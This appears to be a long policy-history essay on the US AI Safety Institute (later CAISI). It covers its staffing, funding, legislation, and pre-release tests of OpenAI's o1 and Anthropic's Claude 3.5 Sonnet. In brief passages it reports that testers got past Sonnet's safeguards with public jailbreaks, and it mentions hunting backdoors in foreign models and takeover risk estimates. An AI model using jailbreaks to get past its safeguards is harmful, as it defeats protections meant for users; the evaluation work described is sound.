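Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi on 7 February 2024, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, dated 16 April, announced the other five. The U.S. Department of Commerce's fuller version, under the same title, gives their duties and earlier jobs.

| Leader | Post | Background |
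|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | National Economic Council at the White House |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST's AI programme |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founder of ARC, formerly at OpenAI |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California, formerly at the Pentagon's and the intelligence agencies' research arms |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce's Economic Development Administration |
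| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University, political science |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House science office, formerly at NIST |

Christiano is the only one of the seven who clearly belonged to the safety community. Four of the others came straight from government jobs. Latonero had worked on both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Biden's executive order, so his background closely fits the Washington account of the institute's origin.

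The count of one in seven understates the community's position, though, because Christiano got the job closest to the institute's distinctive purpose. Commerce said he would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", with a focus on capabilities that worried national security officials. The count also leaves out the technical staff below the leadership, who would have done most of the testing.

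The institute already had capability evaluations and red-teaming on its agenda months before Raimondo appointed Christiano, a safety researcher. Husch Blackwell reported that NIST held a public workshop on the institute on 17 November 2023 and then set up five working groups for members of its consortium. One group covered capability evaluations and another covered red-teaming.

### The reported staff revolt

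In March 2024, before Commerce had confirmed Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to help others the most, and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. One source said the department had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing.

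VentureBeat's story relied on anonymous sources, described as "at least two sources with direct knowledge". It did not say whether any of them worked at NIST, or how many people had threatened to leave. The Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing. Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST employees who might be about to quit and found none, but this is weak evidence against the story because people rarely announce that they are thinking of resigning.

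Nobody quoted in either article flatly denied the story. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the appointment. He said that Biden's order asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. That was generous, since Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science. He knew how to test a model, but he would have needed other people to judge its advice on pathogens. Kaushik also wrote that a quick hire deserved praise because the order set tight deadlines.

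Kaushik also had some sympathy for the scientists. He told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and was now in "uncharted territory", and said it would be a shame if the agency lost its best people over the appointment.

A measurement scientist might understandably have been uneasy about Christiano's forecasts. He had said on a podcast in 2023 that he saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which humans die. In a blog post, he gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but warned that his numbers were guesses and often changed. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a critic of such forecasts, told Ars Technica that the underlying problem was that Biden had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios." If she was right, Biden's order had already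 created the demand for someone like Christiano.

VentureBeat also reported that Raimondo herself chose Christiano. The claim is as thinly sourced as the rest of the story. But if it is true, the head of the department was willing to risk a fight with NIST's scientists to put a safety researcher in charge of testing, which counts against the idea that she only wanted something to announce at a summit.

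Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's choice of Paul Christiano would not show that safety researchers had persuaded her to create the institute. By early 2024 she needed someone who had tested frontier models before release, and very few people had. Christiano had also served on the advisory board of Britain's taskforce, so choosing him fits equally well with the view that the United States was following Britain.

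### The undisclosed research awards

A dispute over research money connects the safety community to the institute around the time of its founding. On 2 November 2023, the day after Raimondo and Harris announced the institute, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman, gave this account in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* and said there had been no apparent competition and no public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at its public session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

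On 14 December six members of the committee, three from each party, sent NIST's director the letter criticising AI safety research. They complained that this research often hid "behind secrecy" and offered no evidence for its claims. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reports that they also worried about paying for evaluation methods that lacked validity and asked for a briefing on how NIST would award the money.

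The members did not name either group. An AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a large technology company, both anonymous, told Politico that one was RAND, the think tank that had helped with Biden's order. Their claim fits a footnote in the letter that criticises a RAND study of AI and biological risk for lacking academic peer review. But the policy professional's company might have had to deal with the institute, and the policy professional had a low opinion of the institute's likely partners. "There's no benchmarks that they're using," this person said of researchers who study existential risk.

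RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". According to a WIRED article copied in AIPressRoom's *America’s Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*, NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo said only that the agency had received the letter and would respond through the appropriate channels. NIST's answer is consistent with Vaughan's account if the plan was tentative, or if NIST dropped it once the committee objected.

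NIST had probably been talking to its two research partners before 1 November, since it could hardly have picked them overnight. If RAND was one of them, a think tank with large grants from the safety community's main funder was part of the institute's plans from the start. I know of no public evidence that connects the community more closely with Commerce's decision.

It still does not show where the idea came from. An agency can hire an organisation to carry out someone else's plan, and the US government has paid RAND for research since the 1940s. NIST was short of staff and money, and would have needed outside help no matter who had proposed the institute.

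### Three products of the same agency

If safety researchers changed the institute's work, it should look different from what NIST's other AI staff were producing at the time. Three pieces of NIST's work from 2024 allow a rough comparison. In May, NIST launched ARIA, a programme for assessing AI in realistic use. On 26 July, the deadline in Biden's order, it released the institute's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), and a profile that adapts the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI (NIST AI 600-1).

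| | Misuse draft (AI 800-1) | Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | The institute | NIST's AI staff, with the public working group on generative AI | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory |
| Risks covered | Deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery | Twelve, including weapons information, false statements, bias, privacy and environmental cost | Harms and benefits that appear when people use a system |
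| Kind of testing | Developers measure dangerous capabilities before release | Organisations choose from about 200 suggested actions | Model tests, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users |

The misuse draft looks the most like the safety community's work. It advises developers to estimate a new model's dangerous capabilities from what existing models can do before building it, and not to release it until they have the risk under control. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed much the same sequence in 2023. The draft also resembles a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards, or a pause, if a model becomes dangerous enough. Christiano had written in October 2023 that sufficiently good policies of this kind "could dramatically reduce risk", as Ars Technica noted.

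ARIA was very different from this. In one of its pilot scenarios, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a clever and harmless stand-in for keeping protected information secret. Such a test can show how a system behaves with real users, but not whether a model can provide instructions for making a nerve agent.

The generative AI profile complicates the comparison because it also covers weapons information. NIST's ordinary staff, working with a large group of volunteers, had put chemical and biological weapons on their list of risks without the institute. But they treated weapons as one of twelve risks, and they gave organisations actions to choose from instead of a procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

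The two documents do differ, but the difference is only moderate evidence that hiring safety researchers mattered. Biden had asked NIST for both before Christiano arrived, and one was to be guidance on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. Anyone writing that guidance would have produced something narrower than the profile, and would probably also have read the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published. The most likely effect of hiring safety researchers was a more detailed and more demanding draft on the same subject.

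NIST still runs evaluations in its own style. On 27 July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. Developers' models answer questions in an isolated environment on "blind" data, which nobody outside NIST has seen. NIST promises to tell developers how their models compare with others on the same data and metrics. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the initial tasks are all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on safety analysis, but none of these tasks tests whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

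AITE tests newer models but is otherwise very close to NIST's face recognition tests. NIST followed it in August with a draft framework that helps organisations build their own evaluations in four stages (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). We would expect this if NIST, left alone, extends its traditional methods to new technology. As with ARIA, though, NIST's other staff may have left work on dangerous capabilities to the institute.

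The influence may also have run from NIST to the institute. In January 2026 the institute published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests for language models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) highlights the draft's advice that testers first write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. The House committee had asked for this kind of rigour in 2023.

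### The agreements and the joint tests

On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements with the institute. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

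In both cases the institutes had the model for a limited period and gave their findings to the developer before release. They used several methods. They asked questions with known answers, had experts watch the model at work, and set it tasks to carry out as an agent. In the agent tasks, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report on Sonnet, the testing software repeated a simple loop:

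1. It sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything the model had done so far.
2. The model reasoned in writing about the situation and proposed a command.
3. The software ran the command in a sealed virtual computer and added the output to the record.

The loop ended when the model solved the task or ran out of steps. Staff first tried a preliminary version on practice tasks and fixed anything that hindered the model, such as a confusing prompt. The table gives the main scores from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, alongside the score of the best older model in each comparison.

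| Test | New Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

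Many of these differences are small. On 40 challenges, the gap between 32.5% and 35% amounts to one challenge, and the standard error is about seven percentage points if each challenge is scored as solved or unsolved. The clearest American finding was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had.

The American institute tested Sonnet on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of them. But it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it software for analysing such sequences. The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards. In most cases the American institute got past them with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

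The institutes warned against treating the results as evidence of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release", and they had not measured how much a model would help a real attacker. But government employees had now examined unreleased frontier models.

### Could someone else have done the testing in 2024?

Testing a frontier model takes knowledge of the subject being tested, such as hacking or virology, and skill at getting the model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation. The developer also has to trust the testers with its most valuable product.

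Subject knowledge was the easiest to replace, because the institute was already borrowing it from other agencies. In the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber evaluation, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. They probably knew far more about those subjects than most safety researchers.

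The American institute also didn't need to hire safety researchers to get its test questions. For Sonnet, it relied on four public datasets: Cybench for hacking, MLAgentBench for machine learning, LAB-Bench for biology and HarmBench for safeguards. Capable engineers with no concern about catastrophe could have downloaded and used them. Stanford researchers led the work on the first two, and FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology, made LAB-Bench. Only HarmBench came partly from the safety community, through the Center for AI Safety.

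The British tests were harder to copy because Britain's institute had developed 32 of its 47 cyber challenges, and some of its jailbreaks, privately. A developer cannot train a model on unpublished questions, either deliberately or by accident. The American institute was a year younger as a working organisation and had less original material to show. This suggests that Christiano had not yet given it much beyond what was already in the academic literature, at least in the work it published.

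Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, is the strongest argument that hiring safety researchers made a difference. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they redesigned their agents to help it recover from its errors. A tester who ran the standard software would have recorded lower scores and might have underestimated the model. ARC's testers had been working on this kind of problem since before GPT-4's release. Academics who built AI agents and some security contractors had similar skills, but few of them had worked with unreleased models or looked for abilities that a developer would prefer not to find.

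Companies could also turn to testers outside the American government. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says that METR, which grew out of ARC's testing group, independently assessed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes Anthropic's model card as saying that Britain had tested an earlier version that June and shared its results with the American institute. The post's author suspected that Britain had only shallow access and could easily have missed a dangerous capability. So Washington would still have learned something about these models without its own testers. But METR and the British institute also depended on safety researchers, so they could substitute for Christiano's team but not for the AI safety community.

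Christiano's past work with OpenAI and Anthropic gave him an obvious advantage in gaining their trust. This may have made the agreements of August 2024 quicker to negotiate, although both companies also had commercial and political reasons to cooperate with the government. Later agreements suggest that personal connections were not essential. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed, and the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and experts from several agencies could take part, including in classified settings. By then, though, the institute had a track record that a new office would have lacked in 2024.

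Officials evidently still valued this background in 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that the Trump administration planned to make Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, the institute's director, then changed its mind.

A mixed team of agency experts, academics and contractors could probably have run most of the American tests the institute published in 2024. It would have started later, perhaps by several months, because somebody would have had to assemble the team and teach its virologists and hackers to work with language models. Its cyber tests might have been just as good. It would have been more likely to underrate a model that needed coaxing to show what it could do, and less likely to ask whether one AI system could improve another, a question that interested safety researchers much more than it did the security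 agencies.

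## What the small budgets show about who wanted the institute

The Commerce Department could open the institute without Congress, but only Congress could give it dedicated funding. The institute's budgets are therefore a fairly good record of how much anyone outside the department wanted it, since support is harder to exaggerate in a budget than in a press release.

### The first $10 million

Congress had appropriated no money for the institute when Raimondo announced it, a month into fiscal year 2024. NIST also had little money to spare. WIRED reported in December 2023 that the government's AI safety plan faced a "budget crunch", and many of NIST's buildings were in such disrepair that researchers had to work around the problems.

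On 5 January 2024, two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, wrote to the Senate's appropriators urging them to include $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). They wrote that it was "our understanding" that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, help set up a joint research centre, and support the consortium. So they had probably heard the plan from NIST, or from someone who knew it.

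The letter therefore looks more like support for an executive branch request than a demand that started in Congress. The senators justified the money by citing the Bletchley summit, American leadership in AI and support for industry. They mentioned "challenges and risks" but not weapons or loss of control.

In March Congress allowed "up to $10 million" for the institute but did not guarantee any particular amount. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called the money a "down payment" and said he had "fought for this funding", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The four senators also described it as initial funding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Schumer had an obvious reason to claim credit, but he evidently thought the institute was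 worth being associated with.

In the same law, Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to a letter from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other organisations. The appropriators still made room for the institute, which suggests that they wanted it. But they may have mostly allowed NIST to move existing money to it, rather than providing new money.

The administration soon found a second source of money for the institute, the Technology Modernization Fund. Congress created this fund to help agencies update their technology, and a board of federal officials chooses the projects. *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (Nihill and Alder, 2024) reported that the Energy and Commerce departments would receive a combined $13.8 million from the fund. Only part of that was for the institute, but officials were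 adding to its budget without asking Congress to vote on the addition.

### Three years at the same level

The institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The table compares that funding with the requests and with NIST's total budget, using figures for 2025 to 2027 from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

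| Fiscal year | Request | Money for the institute | NIST's total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, from four senators | Up to $10 million | Cut by more than 10% |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work as a whole | $10 million | $1,157 million |
| 2026 | Cuts to NIST overall | Up to $10 million | $1,847 million |
| 2027 | $27 million for the institute | Undecided in mid-November 2026 | $854 million requested |

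According to the coalition letter, which cites NIST's budget submission, the $47.7 million in Biden's 2025 request was extra money for AI research, standards and testing across NIST's main research account. We therefore can't tell from that figure how much Biden wanted for the institute alone. Congress never passed a normal spending bill for 2025. It funded the government for the whole year through a continuing resolution, which mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level.

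The 2026 budget is the most revealing, because Congress could no longer claim it lacked money. It rejected President Trump's proposed cuts and raised NIST's total by $690 million. Almost all of the increase, $663 million, was for one-time projects that individual members of Congress had chosen, about 66 times as much as Congress allowed for the institute.

Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI spending but only a maximum for the institute's share. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes instructions for NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of it going through the institute. Congress still took an interest in what the institute would do. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that Congress told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities.

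For 2027, the Trump administration requested $27 million for the institute, although it wanted to cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter, even excluding one-time projects. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats, and another $5 million to publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". As in 2024, the executive branch asked for more than Congress had provided.

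Congress has not yet settled funding for fiscal year 2027. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the year began on 1 October, and stopgap funding runs until 11 December 2026 (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). The House bill would give NIST about $1 billion (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the institute.

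### How many people $10 million pays for

The 2027 budget request gives a rough idea of how many people the institute could afford. The administration asked for $16.05 million more for the institute and 34 new posts for NIST's AI work. If all the posts were for the institute, each would cost about $472,000, including pay, computing, contracts and other expenses. At that rate, $10 million would cover 21 people.

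Anthropic's 2023 proposal for NIST implies a higher cost per person: $15 million for 22 posts, or about $680,000 each. At that rate, the institute's budget would cover 15 people. If the whole budget went to staff, at an assumed $250,000 each with benefits, it would cover 40. A reasonable guess is about 20 people, within a range of 15 to 40. The institute could also borrow experts from other agencies, as it did for its tests in 2024, so more people could work on an evaluation.

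Twenty people can test a few models for a few dangers, but not while also writing guidance, running a consortium and working with a dozen foreign governments. Pay makes the shortage worse. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources".

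### The gap with Britain

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the institute's budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's, in a story ABC News (2026) also carried. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American institute's and its staff at more than three times. The British budget figures below are $10 million multiplied by these funding ratios.

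| Source of the ratio | American institute, per year | British institute, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026 | $10 million | Just under $60 million |
| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million | About $80 million |

The two estimates may differ because of exchange rates, or because they count different years or different kinds of spending. By either estimate, the gap between the American and British institutes' budgets is large, especially since the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's.

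The funding gap counts somewhat against the idea that the United States simply copied Britain. Sunak's government committed £100 million when the taskforce had almost no staff, while Washington announced an institute and then looked for money. But some of the gap comes from how the two countries are governed. A British prime minister with a majority can usually get the budget he wants through Parliament. Biden could not, so the gap shows more about Congress than about how much his officials wanted the institute.

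### Attempts to write the institute into law

Supporters wanted money from Congress, and they also wanted it to authorize the institute in law so that a later commerce secretary could not close it at will.

Cantwell introduced the Senate bill on 18 April 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists eight cosponsors, including Young, Rounds, Schumer and the conservative Republican Marsha Blackburn. As introduced, the bill would have had the institute carry out regular capability evaluations, with red-teaming if its director saw fit. It would also have doubled the number of technical experts NIST could hire under special pay rules, from 15 to 30. The institute's mission in the bill covered voluntary best practices, the government's own use of AI, and innovation, but did not mention weapons or loss of control.

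In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". The Science Committee approved it by voice vote on 11 September (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Obernolte and Lieu left "safety" out of the name nine months before the Trump administration did the same. Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, said the day's bills did not impose regulations and praised this one for helping AI development reflect American values.

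Both bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate committee had sent an amended version of its bill to the full Senate on 18 December, which left hardly any time for a vote.

Obernolte tried again in 2026 with a new bill, which the Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is closer to the institute's actual work than the Senate's 2024 bill was. It would have the institute sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their systems for risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in classified settings if necessary. The institute would have no regulatory power, and no government could use the information a company provided to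 regulate that company's related activities. The law would expire after five years.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody knew how much the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, though Congress would still have had to appropriate it.

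The bill appears not to have reached a vote of the full House by 1 December 2026, and it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also put a section on the institute in a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but their cooperation may not last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on another AI bill they wrote together. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will decide what happens next.

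### Who signed the letters

The coalition letter of 23 April 2024 asked for money for NIST, not for the passage of Cantwell's bill, which had been introduced five days earlier. Its 88 signatories included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Palantir, but also the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, several universities and the National Retail Federation.

Only about eight signatories clearly belonged to the safety community, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A generous count might reach 15. But the Center for AI Safety also helped lead the campaign, which takes far more effort than signing. Anthropic did not sign, although it had campaigned for NIST funding a year earlier.

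Support continued on a smaller scale. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had helped lead the 2024 effort, organised another letter on NIST funding, with two dozen signatories. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

### Did the institute depend on a few officials?

The small budgets may mean that Congress itself had little desire for the institute, which would then have depended on a few officials and the people who advised them. The order of events supports this. Congress had not funded or authorized a testing office before Raimondo announced one, and the senators who then asked for money repeated NIST's plan for it. Congress never raised the cap on the institute's funding in the three budgets that followed.

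Bipartisan sponsorship and industry support weaken this explanation only slightly. Nearly all of that support came after the institute existed, and cosponsoring a bill takes little effort. A company that signs a letter asking taxpayers to fund NIST spends almost nothing and might get useful standards in return. This support shows that an institute would have met little resistance in Congress, whoever proposed it, but not that Congress would have proposed one itself.

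The House Science Committee is the best counterexample. Its leaders criticised AI safety research in December 2023, yet the committee voted for a federal AI evaluation centre in September 2024 and again in 2026. Members who distrusted the safety community's research had their own reasons to want AI evaluated, and by 2026 some of them were talking about spending $100 million on it. If the institute had not existed by then, Congress might well have created something like it, though probably not quickly, since it had failed to pass a bill for the existing one.

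So a few people in the executive branch probably made the difference in 2023. The budgets don't show who persuaded them, if anyone did. The institute would have received the same $10 million whether Raimondo and Kelly relied on safety researchers, British officials or their own judgement.

### Was it too small to matter?

A more dismissive view is that the institute was so small that it hardly matters who brought it about. Congress gave it at most $30 million over three fiscal years, and even with the entire Technology Modernization Fund award the total would be under $44 million.

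The main reason to reject this view is that the institute had access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic granted that access without payment, by voluntary agreement, in August 2024, when the institute was operating on its first $10 million. A team of 20 that can examine a model before its release may learn something that a much larger team without access cannot.

However, access is only valuable if someone acts on the results. According to Transformer, the institute had little influence on the government's decisions in 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restrictions. The companies' reports on those models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American institute may have found problems that the companies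 did not publish, but the comparison still reflects poorly on it.

More money would probably have helped the institute find more vulnerabilities, but it is less clear that it would have made officials listen. Transformer describes the institute's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and attributes the institute's weakness to a lack of authority as well as money. The British institute also lacks regulatory power but has closer ties to the rest of its government.

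The institute's low cost also means that another agency could more easily have done its work if it had never been created. The Energy Department or the NSA could have found $10 million and 20 people without asking Congress for a new programme. They would have had more trouble in 2024 setting up an arrangement that companies trusted enough to hand over unreleased models.

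## Whether a government opposed to the safety movement still wanted model testing

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, many of his advisers distrusted the AI safety community and its aims. They inherited the AI Safety Institute, which the commerce secretary could close without asking Congress. Their handling of it is the closest thing to a test of whether the government wanted model testing for its own reasons.

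### The decision to keep it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, but Commerce took more than four months to settle the institute's future. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it inside NIST and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained about "censorship and regulations", though the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

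The duties in the same statement were much less hostile to testing. Lutnick wanted the institute to:

- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, and look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the foreign ones;
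- write guidelines on AI security and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- work on evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Lutnick kept the tests that most resembled what safety researchers had proposed. He dropped watermarking, discrimination and privacy, the broader remit Harris had defended in London. But he left out the risk that an AI system might evade human control, and the word "demonstrable" seems chosen to exclude it. All the dangers he listed had worried national security officials before ChatGPT existed.

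People disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for NIST's funding and had an interest in saying the institute had survived. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie was mostly right that the tests continued, and Carvao that the reasons for them had changed. Checking whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon takes the same work whether officials fear a catastrophe or a foreign rival.

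In July 2025 the administration gave the institute more to do. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists government leadership in "Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models" among its goals, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the institute would do this work in partnership with the developers. Under the plan, the institute was also to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish guidelines to help other agencies run their own evaluations.

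All this is good evidence that the new officials saw some value in model testing, but weaker evidence that they would have started it. By June 2025 the institute already had staff, signed agreements with two leading companies, and supporters in both parties and in industry. Closing it would have saved about $10 million a year but annoyed those supporters. To found it, an official would have had to propose the idea, find the money and persuade companies to hand over unreleased models.

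Some of the safety community's ideas also evidently reached the administration, even after the community had lost its access to the White House. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* lists several of the think tank's recommendations that appear in the plan, including tighter export controls on AI chips and research on AI security. The think tank has a reason to claim credit, and neither example concerns government testing. But the Institute for Law & AI also welcomed the plan's attention to interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, two subjects that safety researchers had promoted for years.

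### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the institute. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Commerce said only that it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded, according to The Daily Signal. But MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that Commerce asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

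The White House probably objected to Anthropic, not to model testing. In February Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards against autonomous weapons and surveillance for the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Yet the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company had given only about 40 organisations access.

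Commerce's first choice is more informative than its change of mind, because officials with no sympathy for the safety movement needed someone who understood frontier models and looked in much the same small pool of people as Raimondo had in 2024.

They replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall is closer to the director we might expect if the safety community had never been involved, since the Energy Department was one of the agencies most likely to have done the work instead.

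On 5 May, less than two weeks after Commerce announced Fall's selection, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The staff must have done most of the negotiating before he arrived. The agency had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

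By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the companies had still not released. NIST did not say how many of these it had done since Trump took office. But the institute had published only two tests of unreleased models in 2024, so it probably did most of the 40 under his administration.

Fall resigned in July, after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the institute. Commerce said a permanent director could follow within weeks, but there was still none on 8 November. If the administration had badly wanted the institute to succeed, it would presumably have tried harder to fill the job.

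### What Trump ordered in June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, having postponed it the month before, as the headline of Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) records. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for assessing frontier models that works roughly like this:

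1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
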